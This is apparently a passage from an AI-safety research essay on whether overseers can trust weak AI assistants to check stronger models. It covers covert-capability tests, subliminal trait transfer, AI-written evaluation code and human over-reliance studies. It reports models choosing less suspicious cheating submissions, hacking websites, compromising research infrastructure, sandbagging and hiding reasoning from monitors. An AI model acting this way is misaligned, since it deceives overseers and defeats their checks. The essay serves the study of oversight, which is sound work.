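The level also fits an adviser badly, because undermining human control takes far more than misleading one person. Google tracks manipulation under a separate, exploratory level concerned with people who misuse a model. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but Google did not find it significantly more effective than earlier models. This is not very reassuring, because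 those earlier models did so well in the hiring experiment. An overseer choosing an adviser would want to test for manipulation as well as stealth, and to set both limits well below Google's.

### Anthropic's narrowing claim

Anthropic's reports rely less on the argument from inability as its models improve. Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still counted limited ability at long software tasks among its reasons for thinking Claude Opus 4.6 safe. By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, generally no longer relied on limits to the model's ability, except its unreliability and its weakness at acting covertly.

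Anthropic tested three covert abilities: reasoning about something complex without writing it down, keeping a secret while working, and judging when a covert action would succeed. In tests that gave models a secret side task, earlier models almost never completed it unnoticed while writing out long reasoning, but Mythos Preview did so in a few percent of attempts. None of the recent models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation with an AI interrogator, and Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also could not reliably pick good opportunities to act covertly. Anthropic considered these results moderately strong evidence that the model could not reliably perform complex covert tasks.

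Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than Anthropic's previous releases, but its covert abilities grew only modestly. If that is right, an assistant can become much more useful without becoming much better at scheming, which would be very good news for an overseer who trusts the assistant because it is unable to scheme well.

The measurements are shaky, for reasons Anthropic acknowledges. The tests did not closely match the sabotage it worried about, and they put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it unrealistically hard to keep. Anthropic also did not fine-tune the model on the secret-keeping tasks, so it could not rule out sandbagging. Simply training a model to hide things from a monitor would have made it unrealistically good at hiding them, and teaching stealth by example causes much the same problem.

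In one transcript from a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions that all had an unfair advantage, and it picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. A technical error had also exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward system in 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Such training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, and Anthropic did not know whether it had done so here.

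The August 2026 report extends the case to Mythos 5 and to an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the August argument claim by claim. The argument starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Anthropic still reasoned that the risk was very low, and it raised its rating only because it had become less certain.

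### Above the line or below it

One reading of this evidence is that even the strongest models are still too weak to scheme. If so, the capability gap is zero. The engineer can ask the best model available to check her report, and the trust threshold does not yet limit the help she can get. The measured rates of covert success are low in absolute terms, and thezvi, who is sceptical of much of Anthropic's evidence, still thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now.

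On a cautious reading, the evidence cannot support so much trust, and the threshold should be much lower. As thezvi points out, the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. The same commentary describes an incident in which models under test at Anthropic had unintended access to the open internet and in three cases hacked real websites. The company did not notice until a large review afterwards, though nothing suggests that the models were hiding what they did. If overseers can miss misconduct that isn't hidden, their failure to observe hidden misconduct is weaker evidence that there is none than it seems.

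Which reading an overseer should act on depends on how much she stands to lose, so she could reasonably trust the same model with one job and not with another. Suppose "unlikely" means a probability of 10%. If deception would do four times as much harm as the better assistant would do good, she can accept any probability under 20% under the formula, and she can use the strongest model. For control software on an electricity grid, the ratio may be 99 or far higher, which lowers the limit to 1% or far less, so 10% is much too high.

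Anthropic's claim is also too narrow for an overseer who relies on a model's advice. It concerns complex covert tasks that a model would have to perform reliably inside a company that is watching for them. A model that fails at those tasks could still mislead a hurried reader once. The cautious reading therefore seems right for high-stakes advice, even if Anthropic is correct about its own risks.

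### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Suppose that the line falls at models that can handle tasks which take a skilled person one hour. Suppose also that the best models start at the same point, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every four months. Both figures are assumptions. After t months the frontier is ahead by a factor of 2^(t/4), so it is eight times ahead after a year. A slower doubling time makes a large difference:

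| Time since the frontier crossed the line | Trusted assistant | Frontier, doubling every 4 months | Frontier, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 1 hour | 8 hours | about 3 hours |
| 2 years | 1 hour | 64 hours | about 11 hours |

METR estimates something similar, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes humans. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 its revised estimate for models released since 2023 was a doubling about every 4.3 months. At that rate, frontier models would complete tasks about seven times as long as frontier models did a year earlier.

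The table also needs a starting date, and that is where the two readings part. If today's best models are still below the line, the clock has not started. If the line runs close to GPT-4, where Shlegeris's conservative estimate put it, the clock has been running since early 2023. Forty-five months at the slower rate make a gap of more than 80 times, and at the faster rate more than 2,000. Where the line falls therefore matters at least as much as how fast the frontier moves. (A task eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as hard to check, so these ratios overstate or understate the overseer's difficulty by an unknown amount.)

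People outside the developers will also tend to underestimate the gap, because the most capable systems may never be released. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Overseers at Anthropic have to check the work of Model 2, which outsiders may not know exists.

### Making a weak assistant more useful

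The threshold limits scheming ability, and what the overseer wants is usefulness. She gains from anything that raises usefulness alone.

Letting the assistant reason in writing is the best supported way to do this. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could solve far longer mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The company does not think the written reasoning is a complete account of how the model reaches its answers, but it does think that if a topic does not appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not reasoning about it in any long sequence of steps. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it was probably not hiding useful content in the wording. An assistant like this gets most of its extra ability from reasoning the overseer can read. That stops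 being true if developers train the model to make its reasoning look good, and the 8% error shows how easily they can do this by accident.

Tools work in a similar way. A weak assistant with a search engine, a simulator and a program that checks proofs can do much more than it could alone. As Shlegeris argued, tools do not help it plan silently, but they add to what it could accomplish with a plan, and a tool that stores notes gives it somewhere to continue planning. The overseer would have to test the assistant together with its tools. Google aims to test its own models this way, with the kinds of software and extra computation that people are likely to add. It may also check models behind the frontier for material gains in ability. This seems a sensible rule for trusted assistants, since new tools can make an old model more capable than it was when it passed.

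The engineer could also use narrow specialists, such as one model that only checks the algebra in derivations and another that only looks for memory errors in code. Neither needs to know anything about people or AI. But developers usually make a specialist by giving a general model further training on one task, and the model keeps its general knowledge. A model trained from scratch on algebra would be safer, but probably much worse at reading a derivation embedded in forty pages of English. The engineer would also have to combine the specialists' findings herself, and she wanted an assistant largely because she could not see how the parts of the report fitted together.

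A developer could instead keep the general model but remove facts about AI oversight from its training data, such as how companies test models, what monitors look for and what researchers have written about scheming. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted extensive later attempts to train the knowledge back in and lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt. An adviser's prompt contains a lot of information about its situation, including the fact that somebody is asking for advice. Filtering would remove almost nothing that the grid engineer's assistant needs, but it would remove the knowledge an assistant needs to help someone check AI safety research.

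The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument raised a more general difficulty, which is that customers will pay for the abilities a schemer needs. An agent that notices what is blocking it on a computer finishes more work. An assistant that can keep a password secret is a better product, and the same skill could help it conceal an aim. Commercial developers will therefore tend to push their models over the threshold without intending to, and nobody should expect them to hold these skills down while they keep improving their models.

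This objection is strong for situational awareness but weaker for some kinds of stealth. Few customers want an assistant whose reasoning they cannot follow, and Mythos Preview's mixed results suggest that commercial training does not improve every covert skill at once. The objection also does not rule out a purpose-built assistant that an overseer commissions, or an old model whose weights somebody has kept. But a purpose-built assistant has a small market and would have to compete for money and researchers with general models that do more.

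### Trust by design

All these methods keep the threshold and try to get more out of the models beneath it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that would not need a threshold. In this system, called *Scientist AI*, a world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both account for uncertainty. The system does not act in the world and has no goals of its own, so in principle it has no hidden aim to pursue, however capable it becomes.

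This is a claim about design, like the argument that a pure text predictor has no agenda, but it better addresses the worry that a model trained on human writing will learn human concealment. The Scientist AI is supposed to explain what people write rather than imitate it, so when it reads a dishonest sentence, it should infer something about why the writer would say it.

This would be a great improvement for the engineer, because she could use the strongest such system anyone could build. She would still need evidence that training had produced the system as designed, rather than one that only gives the right answers in tests. Users could also reintroduce goals. Someone who repeatedly asks the system which action would best achieve an aim, and carries out each answer, has built an agent around a non-agentic system.

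## How a weak assistant can still depend on untrusted models

Suppose the engineer finds a small model and is satisfied that it cannot scheme. But untrusted models may still influence its answers. A stronger model may have written the small model's training text, or the code used to build and test it. The assistant may overlook the same flaws she does. All its information about the grid software may come from the report it is supposed to check.

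### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Developers often make small models useful by *distillation*, which means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to those traits, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Reading the teacher's outputs and removing anything objectionable before training can therefore fail to keep unwanted traits out of the student.

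Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the standard experiment. They instructed a model to love cats and had it continue short lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, which never saw the instruction, on about 25,800 of the remaining lists. When asked to name its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy answered "cat" 87% of the time.

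The 87% student was trained through a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to its weights. Retraining all of a student's weights on the same lists gave a figure of 3%. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had seen a similar contrast and concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of adapters. That seems too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that full retraining also transfers the preference if there is far more data. In any case, adapters are a standard way to specialise a model, so an overseer's assistant may well have been trained with one.

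Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context. They trained one student with a standard opening instruction. When they tested it with the same instruction, about 50% of its answers mentioned wolves. Without the instruction, 13% did, close to the 9% for an untrained model. So an inherited trait may never appear in ordinary use, but a tester may also miss it if their prompt is worded differently from the one used in training.

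*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the original researchers, tested traits closer to the ones the engineer would worry about than a harmless fondness for cats. The team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Some planted behaviours require no strategic skill, so a test of scheming ability would not rule them out.

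Most evidence suggests that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to be closely related models. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training the student to copy the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other respects. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tried to pass three animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model, in both directions, and concluded that none transferred. Skills seem to follow the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues made a Qwen teacher good at counting letters. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a Qwen student improved at counting letters from 27% to as much as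 60%, while a Nemotron student stayed below 10%.

The family condition has exceptions, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested thousands of student models, mostly very small ones. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among these was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded the comparison group, and the median gain among those was under one point.

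Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Pairs from the same model family had no consistent advantage, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this was probably ordinary teaching through the teacher's unfiltered probabilities, which favoured the word "bear" even though the text never mentioned bears. When the experimenters removed animal names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from one small model to a larger one.

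The engineer's worst choice would therefore be an assistant built on the same base model as the report's author and trained on the author's outputs. A smaller model from the same company is a better choice than it might seem, because models of different sizes cannot share starting weights. She would still want to know whether the company had trained it on the larger model's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim to know how much this matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

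The most direct remedy is to use an assistant whose training history is known and includes no stronger model's output. Some older models qualify because developers trained them when there was little AI-written text. For a newer model, the developer would have to record every dataset and teacher model used and show that record to the overseer. Either choice limits the assistant's ability, because older models are weak and a new one trained only on human writing misses the training on stronger models' output that makes many small models good. A developer could also use only teachers weak enough to be trusted themselves, but the student would then have less to learn from.

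### Code and tests written by untrusted models

An assistant depends on the programs that filter its training data, run its training and score its tests, and AI models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September it wrote more than 90% of contributions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of roughly 80% in The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing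 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

These percentages measure the volume of code, most of which probably has nothing to do with how the companies evaluate their models. But AI also does evaluation work. Anthropic's filing lists generating training data, automating evaluations and safety audits, and reviewing code among Claude's jobs. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and in August more than 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort in its research organisation.

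If an untrusted model writes the program that scores the assistant's quiz on scheming, and the program marks some correct answers wrong, the assistant looks weaker than it is and the engineer trusts it when she shouldn't. An accidental bug would have the same effect as a deliberate one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a model could sabotage experimental code or fudge a few numbers, and argues that such small acts are very hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

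There is some evidence that models interfere with the systems around them. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. OpenAI did not report any tampering with another model's training or tests. To sabotage an assistant, a model would have to recognise which code mattered and get a change past reviewers, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that its models are still poor at complex covert work of this kind. This is somewhat reassuring, but it means that the overseer's trust in her weak assistant depends on the strong model's covert abilities, which she chose a weak assistant partly to avoid having to judge.

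One remedy is for people to review everything that goes into the assistant. But Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change, and a test on past changes found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. Claude's review helps with ordinary bugs, but it is of little help to an overseer who doubts Claude. She could ask people to write only the parts that matter most to her, such as the data filter and the scoring program. That is a manageable amount of work, but somebody has to know which parts matter most.

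Another option is to restrict what agents can access, and OpenAI's experience gives an idea of how much this can disrupt research. After the July discovery, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to a locked-down environment. In August, for a different reason, it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments, and the computing power for that class of model fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so the restriction disrupted OpenAI's work as a whole less than its work on Astra.

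An older model would help here too. If Anthropic's figures are typical, people wrote nearly all the code behind models from 2023 and early 2024. But the engineer runs her old model today with current software and a current test program, and models may have written both. She could preserve the original software along with the model, but then she would have to do without later security fixes or pay people to write them.

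### Missing the same flaws

An assistant with a clean history can still share blind spots with the model it checks, or with the person it helps. Goel and colleagues' work on AI judges measures overlap between models in a way that allows for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions, so simple agreement says little. They use

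κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where two models that are wrong in different ways count as disagreeing. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means that they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This bias remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. In a separate comparison, they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This comparison covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025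 or before, and it cannot establish why the mistakes converge.

A weak assistant may do fairly well in this respect because its ability differs from that of frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found very little overlap between the errors of small models and those of frontier judges. Goel and colleagues also found that weak models contain knowledge that stronger ones lack. They trained strong models either on a weak model's answers or on correct answers. On questions that the weak model got right and the strong model trained on correct answers got wrong, the strong model trained on the weak model's answers was right 42% of the time.

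The engineer should also ask how far the assistant's errors overlap with her own. Suppose she misses 30% of the flaws in reports like this one and the assistant misses 40%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. In general, if one checker misses a share p, the other misses a share q, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

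With these figures the square root is about 0.22, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 11 points and leaves about 23%.

| Correlation between their misses | Flaws both miss | Improvement on the engineer alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 18 points |
| 0.25 | about 18% | about 12 points |
| 0.5 | about 23% | about 7 points |
| 0.8 | about 30% | almost none |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes more than half of the assistant's value, even though its accuracy is unchanged. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because subtle flaws are hard for everyone. The calculation also assumes that she reads as carefully as she would without an assistant, and that she recognises a real flaw when the assistant points it out.

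A less accurate assistant can therefore be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the overseer's. If an assistant misses 25% of flaws and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with hers, about 17.4% of flaws get past both. If it misses 40% with a correlation of 0.2, about 16.5% do. An overseer who has to accept a weak model can make up some of the loss by choosing one that tends to miss different flaws than she does.

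Using a model from an independent developer, the usual suggestion, should help somewhat, because Kim and colleagues found extra overlap among models from the same company. But Goel and colleagues found convergence among models from different developers, and their preliminary analysis suggests that unconventional architectures may not increase diversity much. A nominally independent developer may also have trained its model on the untrusted model's outputs. And if the engineer can't run the other company's model on her own computers, she has to send that company a confidential report about an electricity grid.

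She could instead measure the overlap directly, by giving people and candidate assistants a set of reports with known flaws and choosing the assistant that catches what people miss. Experts would have to prepare the reports, which is expensive. They can plant only flaws they know about, so the test may underestimate the overlap for flaws nobody has thought of.

### Seeing only what the author wrote

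None of this helps if the assistant sees misleading evidence. The engineer gives her assistant the report, the simulation results and the code, all of which the author model produced. If the author model ran forty simulations and left out the four in which the grid failed, the assistant can check every figure from the other thirty-six and correctly tell her that they add up. She would then sign, even if the assistant is honest, competent and independently built.

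Missing evidence also affects both checkers. Suppose a fifth of the flaws leave no trace in anything the author supplied. The engineer and her assistant both miss all of these, so even if their errors on the rest are independent, the share that neither catches rises from 12% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 30%. A better assistant would still miss the flaws that left no trace. A stronger author might also persuade a weak assistant that a real problem is harmless, much as the assistants in the hiring experiment persuaded people to choose the wrong applicant. That experiment does not show how easily one model can mislead another, however.

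AI companies depend on such inputs in their own work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, but a Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes. OpenAI also used an agent to classify whether its agents had completed researchers' tasks. Neither company conceals this, and they may have no practical alternative at their volume of work. But even a person who checks the resulting chart carefully still relies on a model's classification of what models did.

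The remedy is direct access to the evidence. The engineer could give her assistant the original measurements from the grid, logs that the author model could not edit, and a simulator in which to repeat the runs. METR did something like this, using considerable resources, when it worked from the agents' transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders also need permission to see the evidence. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees', but few overseers outside a laboratory can expect that.

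Repeating only part of the work takes less effort, but it is much better at catching widespread misreporting than a single omission. If the report relies on 400 simulation runs and the author misreported twenty of them, repeating sixty at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one misreported run, but the chance is only 15% if the author misreported just one. Repeating runs also won't reveal a dangerous condition that the author never simulated, unless somebody thinks of testing it.

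Direct access also requires more skill from the assistant. Raw logs are harder to read than a strong model's summary because they are long and full of irrelevant detail, and a model from 2023 may not be able to make sense of them. If it can't, the engineer would have to choose between an old assistant whose history she knows and a newer one that can use the evidence.

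## How much assistants improve human checking

A weak assistant with a clean history and direct access to the evidence may still do little to improve the engineer's verdict. For a flaw in the grid report to change her mind, the assistant has to notice the flaw and describe it clearly. She then has to check the description carefully and correctly judge that the flaw is real. Experiments with people suggest that this last judgement is unreliable, and that seeing an assistant's opinion can make it worse.

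### From a flaw to a better verdict

Suppose the report contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. The assistant flags 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. That gives 12 correct flags and 98 false alarms, 110 in all. If the engineer checks every flag and confirms 70% of the correct ones, she catches about 8 false claims. If she instead checked 110 claims at random with the same care, she would come across about 2 false ones and catch 1 or 2.

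Each of these success rates covers two steps. An assistant that notices 75% of the false claims and describes 80% of those clearly will usefully flag 60% of them. An engineer who properly examines seven of every eight correct flags, and judges 80% of those correctly, will confirm 70%. The rates multiply, so a low rate at one step can keep the overall rate low even when the other steps go well.

The assistant helps by concentrating her attention. A flagged claim is more likely to be false than a random one by a factor of

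(share of false claims flagged) / (share of all claims flagged),

which here is 0.60 / 0.11, or about 5.5. A more sensitive assistant can lower this factor. If it flagged 80% of the false claims but also 30% of the true ones, it would produce 310 flags. An engineer with time for only 110 checks would then catch about 4 false claims, half as many as before, even though her assistant had noticed more of them.

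In the original example, 12 false claims survive. The engineer sees 3 or 4 of these and wrongly dismisses them. The assistant never flags the other 8, which are among 890 unflagged claims. Fewer than 1 in 100 unflagged claims are false, so she has good reason to spend her time elsewhere. But however good her judgement is, she will not catch those 8 unless she also samples unflagged claims. If she could check all 1,000 claims herself and still recognise 70% of the false ones, she would catch 14. So the assistant is useful because her time is short, and it can do harm if it replaces reading she would otherwise have done.

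### Early results with equally strong assistants

The best-known early test used OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote more comprehensive critiques with its help than without it. The assisted critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

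The same team ran the critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who could read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by that much. The rate was about four times as high with the critic's reports, close to the factor in the example, although persuasive but mistaken critiques may account for some of the 24%.

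*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reported that people found more flaws at every level of severity, in about the same time, when a model suggested some. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used.

Also in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the transcripts. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they had not consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy beats the person or the model alone, but it stops being oversight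 once the person knows very little. The transcripts don't establish that people did this, because harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories.

In all of this early work, the assistant was either the model being examined or a closely related one. An overseer who uses only weak assistants can't assume she would get the same benefit.

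### Using people where the AI is unsure

More recent research aims for *complementarity*, combining human and AI judgements to get a better result than either alone. This works only if the human and the AI make different mistakes and somebody knows whose answer to take on each question.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, achieved it on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users and built an AI checker that could search the web. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. A majority vote of ordinary online workers, 475 of whom took part, judged 80.6% correctly. But the checker also produced a confidence score, and on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the checker's rating for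 the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. (They chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which may flatter it a little.)

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested combinations of human and AI answers on a much wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI systems. More than 420 people took part. On the main test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the experiment to reliably distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it gave no useful information.

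Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly, and groups of three unassisted people answered 62.5% correctly. The groups got some questions right that the model got wrong, and vice versa, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. None of the automatic methods for choosing between them came close to that on average.

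### Mistakes that never reach a person

Sending people only the questions on which an AI is unsure has the same weakness as checking only flagged claims. Jain and colleagues' checker made roughly 236 mistakes, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences that went to people. People never saw the other 125 or so, which the checker made with more confidence, so better human raters could not have corrected them.

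Shi and colleagues give a more worrying example. In one of their tasks, people and Sonnet each judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. In 39 cases, people correctly judged the instruction unsafe, but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The selection rule treated this consistency as confidence and kept Sonnet's answer.

An assistant can also leave out the important question when it prepares work for a person. Xu and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-5-mini broke a question into smaller ones, passed the parts it was unsure about to a person, and combined the answers. This helped with fact-finding and long texts. But on 17 questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively, people working alone got 9 right by majority vote, and the system got none. When the conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions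 about gardening and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Seventeen questions is a very small sample, but the failure is easy to understand. The engineer could have the same problem if her assistant divided the grid report into a hundred arithmetic checks and included none on whether the simulations covered the right conditions.

### Following the assistant into its mistakes

*Over-reliance* means following an assistant when one would have done better without it. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because gains on questions the assistant gets right can offset losses on questions it gets wrong.

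In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, this raised individuals' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People mostly gained by adopting good suggestions, which is little help to an overseer who already has the model's answer and wants to know whether it is wrong.

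Shi and colleagues found that a model's help made people worse at correcting its mistakes. They showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a reason, and hid how confident Sonnet was in them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it, but accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People made about 500 useful corrections without help and about 280 with it, though with help they also gave about 190 more right answers to questions that Sonnet had answered correctly. A second kind of help, using Gemini 3 Flash, produced the same pattern, with accuracy on the model's mistakes falling from 36.2% to 21.8%.

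Offering people alternative answers did little to protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection task and 16% on a task about which of two replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they weren't just copying its ranking. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or people may have found that answer attractive on their own.

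One weakness of these comparisons is that different people took part with and without help, and the records do not show that the experimenters assigned them at random. The assistants also worked without web search, which probably explains part of a 26-point fall on one set of factual questions. But such differences are unlikely to explain why two kinds of help, from two models, both raised accuracy where the model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong.

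An assistant can therefore make the engineer's own knowledge less useful. Without help, she might notice a flaw that the assistant misses. After reading its reassuring explanation, she is less likely to notice the flaw, and her errors become more like the assistant's. The calculation in the previous section, where correlated errors removed most of an assistant's value, assumed that the overlap in errors was fixed in advance, but here the assistance itself creates some of that overlap.

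### Research that ends in agreement

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can protect themselves from an assistant's wrong answers by checking them against other sources. In the study, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The experimenters told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

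The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Participants learned a lot from GPT-4, since at the start they typically gave the correct answer a probability of only about 54%. But GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so both groups would on average have done slightly better by accepting its answers and skipping the research, although some individuals beat it.

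Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after they did research, even when those answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but often not much. Take an answer with a 75% chance of being right. If it is right, the research turns up no apparent contradiction 95% of the time. If it is wrong, a hurried non-expert still finds nothing 80% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the answer is right should rise only to

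(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.80) ≈ 78%.

A small rise in confidence in a wrong answer can be reasonable in a single case. Across many wrong answers, though, average confidence should fall, because the contradictions people occasionally find should lower it by more than all the empty searches raise it. Recchia and colleagues measured an average rise, which they attribute to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This seems the likeliest explanation, but GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve of the questions, and the online evidence on those may be unusually misleading. Participants did become less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so their research was of some use.

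The quality of the help mattered too. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 wrote for the twelve wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the truth. Even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. An assistant that cannot identify the errors in its own answer is poorly equipped to direct someone to them.

### Showing evidence and withholding the verdict

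Jain and colleagues found one kind of help that avoided over-reliance. They divided people into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, and gave nine groups different parts of the AI checker's output. Some saw its verdict, its reasoning or its confidence. Others saw only its search results, or the search results with short quotations it had picked out as relevant.

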